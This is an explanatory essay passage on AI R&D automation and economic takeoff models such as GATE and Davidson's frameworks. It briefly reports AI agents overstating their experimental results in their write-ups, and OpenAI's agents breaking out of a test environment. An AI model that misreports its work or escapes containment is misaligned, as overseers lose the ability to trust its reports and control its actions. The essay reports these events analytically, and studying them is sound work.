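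Anthropic staff have tried to measure automation across the whole job. They divided the company's model R&D into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the time people spend on them, and rated how far AI had automated each. Chan and colleagues report that the share AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would go only 1.35 times faster, so most of the present speedup must come from AI helping people with the other 74%. Anthropic has not published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining work resembles what AI already does or mostly requires judgment.

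*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that comes closer to the whole job. Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had described in a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The AI agents ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results.

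This is one technique, and Epoch chose it because it had worked. Many human researchers with the same budget would also have failed to match it. But an automated researcher that overstates its results slows the feedback loop, because someone has to check its work before the next experiment can build on it.

Tests of research taste have had mixed results. According to Chan and colleagues, AI is in some situations better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better of two AI safety proposals, and the best model agreed with experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and newer models did no better in a November rerun.

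The two results are compatible if AI is learning to predict experimental outcomes sooner than it learns which questions are worth asking. Companies can train a model on the outcomes of many past experiments, as Aschenbrenner suggested they would. But their data on the value of proposals is mostly expert opinion, and experts often disagree.

### What the companies expect

OpenAI's deadline for the full researcher is March 2028, later than the AI Futures Project's latest forecast of 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. OpenAI's target may also be easier to reach, because its AI researcher would work under human supervision and need not match the best humans. In a paper with Chan and colleagues, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark of Anthropic extrapolate METR's time horizons to AI R&D projects that take months, and get a date of mid-2028.

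Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and over the summer it paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke out of a test environment. Longer pauses would delay the automated researcher even if the technology were ready.

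## Automating work across the economy

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it can do the whole job of a researcher (*Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Epoch AI, 2025). They call the resulting acceleration a "general automation explosion" rather than an "intelligence explosion".

### What research contributes to growth

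Output per hour worked in the United States grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Official statistics attribute 0.2 percentage points of that to research that private firms paid for, and Erdil and Barnett add about the same amount for public research, so research accounts for roughly 20% of the growth. About half of the growth came from workers having more and better equipment, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning by doing.

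Erdil and Barnett also compare how much output would grow with more labour and with more research. The elasticity of US output with respect to labour is about 0.6, so 10% more labour yields about 6% more output. They estimate that the elasticity for R&D is about a fifth of that, so 10% more research would yield little more than 1%. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company with a capable AI would therefore earn more by selling it for ordinary work than for research. They concede that the data may understate the contribution of research, but even if R&D produced all the productivity growth that didn't come from extra labour and equipment, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour.

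These figures concern where AI's economic value will come from, not what would make AI improve faster. The few thousand people who do frontier AI research account for very little of national output. Automating their work could start an intelligence explosion even if nearly all of the AI industry's revenue came from bookkeeping and customer service.

The essay relies on two other arguments about what would speed up AI: that compute for experiments is scarce, and that an AI able to do all of a researcher's job could already do most other jobs. Its main example is the medical scientist. By its estimate, abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six of the 14 tasks that an occupational survey lists for the job, and for only one of the five most important. The most important task is handling toxic materials safely.

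This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot will soon run a medical laboratory, but AI researchers don't handle toxic materials or prepare tissue samples. Oettl (2026) points out in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that testing a drug or a chip requires physical processes, while almost every stage of software research happens on a computer. An AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times without any physical work. A better argument for Erdil and Barnett's view appears in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, where Erdil (2025) writes that real research jobs are messy and involve much more than writing code and reasoning about results. If so, AI research may be about as hard to automate as remote work in general. OpenAI's agents still often need human help on longer tasks, which gives this some support.

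Erdil and Barnett also observed that decades of partial automation, from software libraries to AI coding tools, had not made research explode. That observation is now much less convincing for AI research, given the speedup at Anthropic that METR attributed mostly to AI.

### When could AI do all remote work?

Erdil's median estimate was that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years, with a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave 2045 as the year for an AI that can do "literally everything" a remote worker does. Tamay Besiroglu, his co-founder at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, gave a date about five years earlier. Besiroglu thinks the term "intelligence explosion" is as misleading as "horsepower explosion" would be for the Industrial Revolution. Engines became much more powerful, but farming,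 transport, finance and law changed at the same time, and the acceleration depended on all of them.

Erdil bases his 20-year estimate partly on revenue trends. He estimates that jobs people could do from home pay about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If chip designer Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that amount in seven or eight years. Erdil expects a slowdown because internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly. He assumes that the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

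Erdil's result depends heavily on which revenue he extrapolates. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach Erdil's $20 trillion around the end of 2030, but it would be surprising if revenue kept growing that fast until it was a thousand times larger. Neither calculation measures what AI can do.

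Erdil's other estimate assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. He assumes that one brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, but this figure is very uncertain.

The 2045 date is for the full automation of remote work. Erdil expects the acceleration to begin earlier, once AI has automated much of the economy. He doesn't rule out the software route, and gave a 10% chance that, at some point in the following decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing hardware no more than doubled.

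### The GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a project that Erdil started, is a computer model of the loop through the whole economy. Investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and algorithms, which raises the world's stock of effective compute. Some of this compute trains AI to do a larger share of tasks, and the rest runs AI workers on those tasks. The AI workers increase output, part of which is reinvested.

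Under the simulation's default settings, AI can do every task once training uses about 10^36.5 operations of effective compute, nearly 11 orders of magnitude more than the largest training run at the start. This number comes from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and Epoch AI considers values from 10^33 to 10^41 plausible. AI can do 20% of tasks at around 10^30.5 operations, and that share rises steadily with each further tenfold increase in compute.

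Until AI can do everything, the tasks left to humans hold back output. The default elasticity between tasks is about 0.61, almost exactly what Tadepalli used for tasks within AI research, and the ceiling has the same form. If AI can do a share f of all tasks and there are unlimited AI workers, total effective labour rises by a factor of at most

(1 − f)^(−2.54)

provided that the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. With 30% of tasks automated, the limit is about 2.5. Even without any new buildings or machinery, this would raise output by 80%. At 50% the limit is almost six.

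Growth can therefore take off long before automation is complete. In the default simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, compared with the world economy's recent growth of about 3% a year. Growth of 30% a year, a common threshold for explosive growth, requires AI that can do 50–70% of tasks.

According to the AI Futures Project, the model reaches full automation in 2034 when run with its median parameters. Epoch AI says that such results are not its forecasts, and that the model probably makes poor predictions close to and after full automation. For instance, the simulated economy stops training AI once AI can do everything humans can, because the model contains no tasks beyond human ability.

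The simulation's early years also look wrong. In it, the best investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They tried to moderate the results by making investors uncertain, letting some of the benefits of research go to other firms, and preventing workers from changing jobs. With all three changes, growth was still 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

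*GATE* acknowledges that it leaves out important influences in both directions. In the model, AI can do physical work without robots, which makes automation too easy, but technology outside AI never improves, which makes growth too slow. The model also measures research effort in money, which matters more for the dispute about triggers. Better AI can speed up AI research only by making the economy richer, so a software intelligence explosion could occur only if the entire economy grew by something like 1,000% a year. *GATE* makes a reasonable case that broad automation would accelerate growth, but it can't test whether automated AI research would do so first.

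### Combining research and production

Tom Davidson's earlier model, described in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), has no single trigger. Takeoff begins when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could do all of them. Each task that AI takes over speeds up its development a little, and investors spend more as they see what it can do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Davidson predicted that takeoff would last about three years and that clearly superhuman AI would follow within a year. His original settings put full automation in 2040, but the AI Futures Project found that newer data on computing power and algorithms move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

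Measuring takeoff by economic value doesn't show which work is automated first. An AI could reach 20% of economic value by handling paperwork in every industry while contributing almost nothing to AI research. Because so few people do AI research, an AI could also do nearly all of it and still be far below 20%.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model that treats the sectors separately. In this model, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors were enough for growth to become infinite within six years.

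A simplified calculation shows how 5% could matter. Suppose that AI research effort is proportional to the quality of software times the quality of hardware, and that AI does all software research but only a share a of hardware research. If human and AI effort multiply together with weights 1 − a and a, progress accelerates when

r(software) + a · r(hardware) > 1.

GATE's default r for hardware, based on data for graphics chips, is 5.2, so at a = 0.05 hardware contributes 0.26. Adding that to a software r of 0.8, at which software progress would fade on its own, gives a combined r of 1.06. That is too close to 1 for a rapid explosion, even before counting the time needed to make the better chips. A chip factory alone takes about two years to build. But the calculation also leaves out the feedback from higher output, which Davidson and colleagues include.

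If their result is right, an explosion requires automation to advance fast enough that the tasks left to humans don't hold back overall progress. It doesn't require a software r above 1 or AI to have automated most of the economy. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will be left to humans.

Other researchers expect the research loop to start the industrial one. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) begins with AI that can do all cognitive work. At first the AI directs human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers and build more robots and factories. By the paper's estimate, the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year with current technology. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has described a similar sequence in interviews, suggests converting existing factories, such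 as car plants, to make robots.

Erdil and Barnett would object to the starting point, because if AI research needs many more chips before it can accelerate, much of the industrial expansion has to come first. The two accounts differ mainly on how far AI can improve before it has robots and factories, and less on what robots and factories could do.

### Learning on the job and slow adoption

Patel doubts the early dates for a different reason. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argues that human employees are valuable because they learn from their own mistakes over months in a job, and that language models can't do this. He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one, which wouldn't work however good the instructions were.

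Difficulty learning on the job would delay an automated researcher as well as an automated accountant, since much of research taste comes from experience with failed experiments. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who doubts most supposed limits of current AI, told readers of the AI Futures Project that learning on the job and learning from little data seemed like plausible limits. AI companies can work around the problem more easily than most employers, because they can train the next model on records of their own experiments, while an accounting firm that buys access to a model usually can't train it on the firm's records.

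Patel also thinks solving the problem could itself cause an intelligence explosion. Copies of one AI would work in many different jobs at once, and the model could combine what they all learned. AI would then improve through wide use in the economy, even if it never rewrote its own algorithms. That would be a version of the broad automation trigger in which the scarce input is experience instead of chips.

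The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly however quickly the technology improves. Electric motors, for instance, did little for productivity until factory owners had redesigned their buildings and production lines around them, which took decades.

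Slow adoption is a stronger objection to broad automation than to the other milestones, because broad automation needs millions of employers to change how they work. A company that automates its own AI research doesn't have to wait for other employers, and its staff already know the tools. Slow adoption might therefore widen the gap between AI companies and everyone else without preventing an intelligence explosion inside those companies. It would still delay the robots, factories and extra chips that the explosion might eventually need.

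### Which work is AI taking over first?

Erdil and Barnett predicted that waves of automation will displace workers on a large scale and change how the public sees AI before AI greatly accelerates science or technology. Chan and colleagues instead expect AI research to be automated before most other work.

Automation has moved quickly inside AI companies. AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. By August, it was doing about a quarter of the company's model R&D with only high-level supervision.

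The rest of the economy seems to have changed much less. Oettl thinks the early evidence shows that AI is changing employment without mass automation. He cites a 2026 study by Crane and Soto of the Federal Reserve, which found the first signs in official statistics that AI is reducing employment in a few parts of the economy.

So far the order of automation fits Chan and colleagues' account better. But employment data measure only the work employers have handed to AI, and existing models may be able to do a good deal of office work they haven't been given. Erdil and Barnett's claim that an AI able to do all research could also do most other jobs is still untested, because no AI can do all research.

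One part of their loop, investment in computing power, has already started even though the jobs data don't show broad automation. In GATE, investors pay for chips well before AI does much work because they expect it to do more later. The present boom in data centres looks like a smaller version of that, and it is already supplying AI companies with far more computing power.
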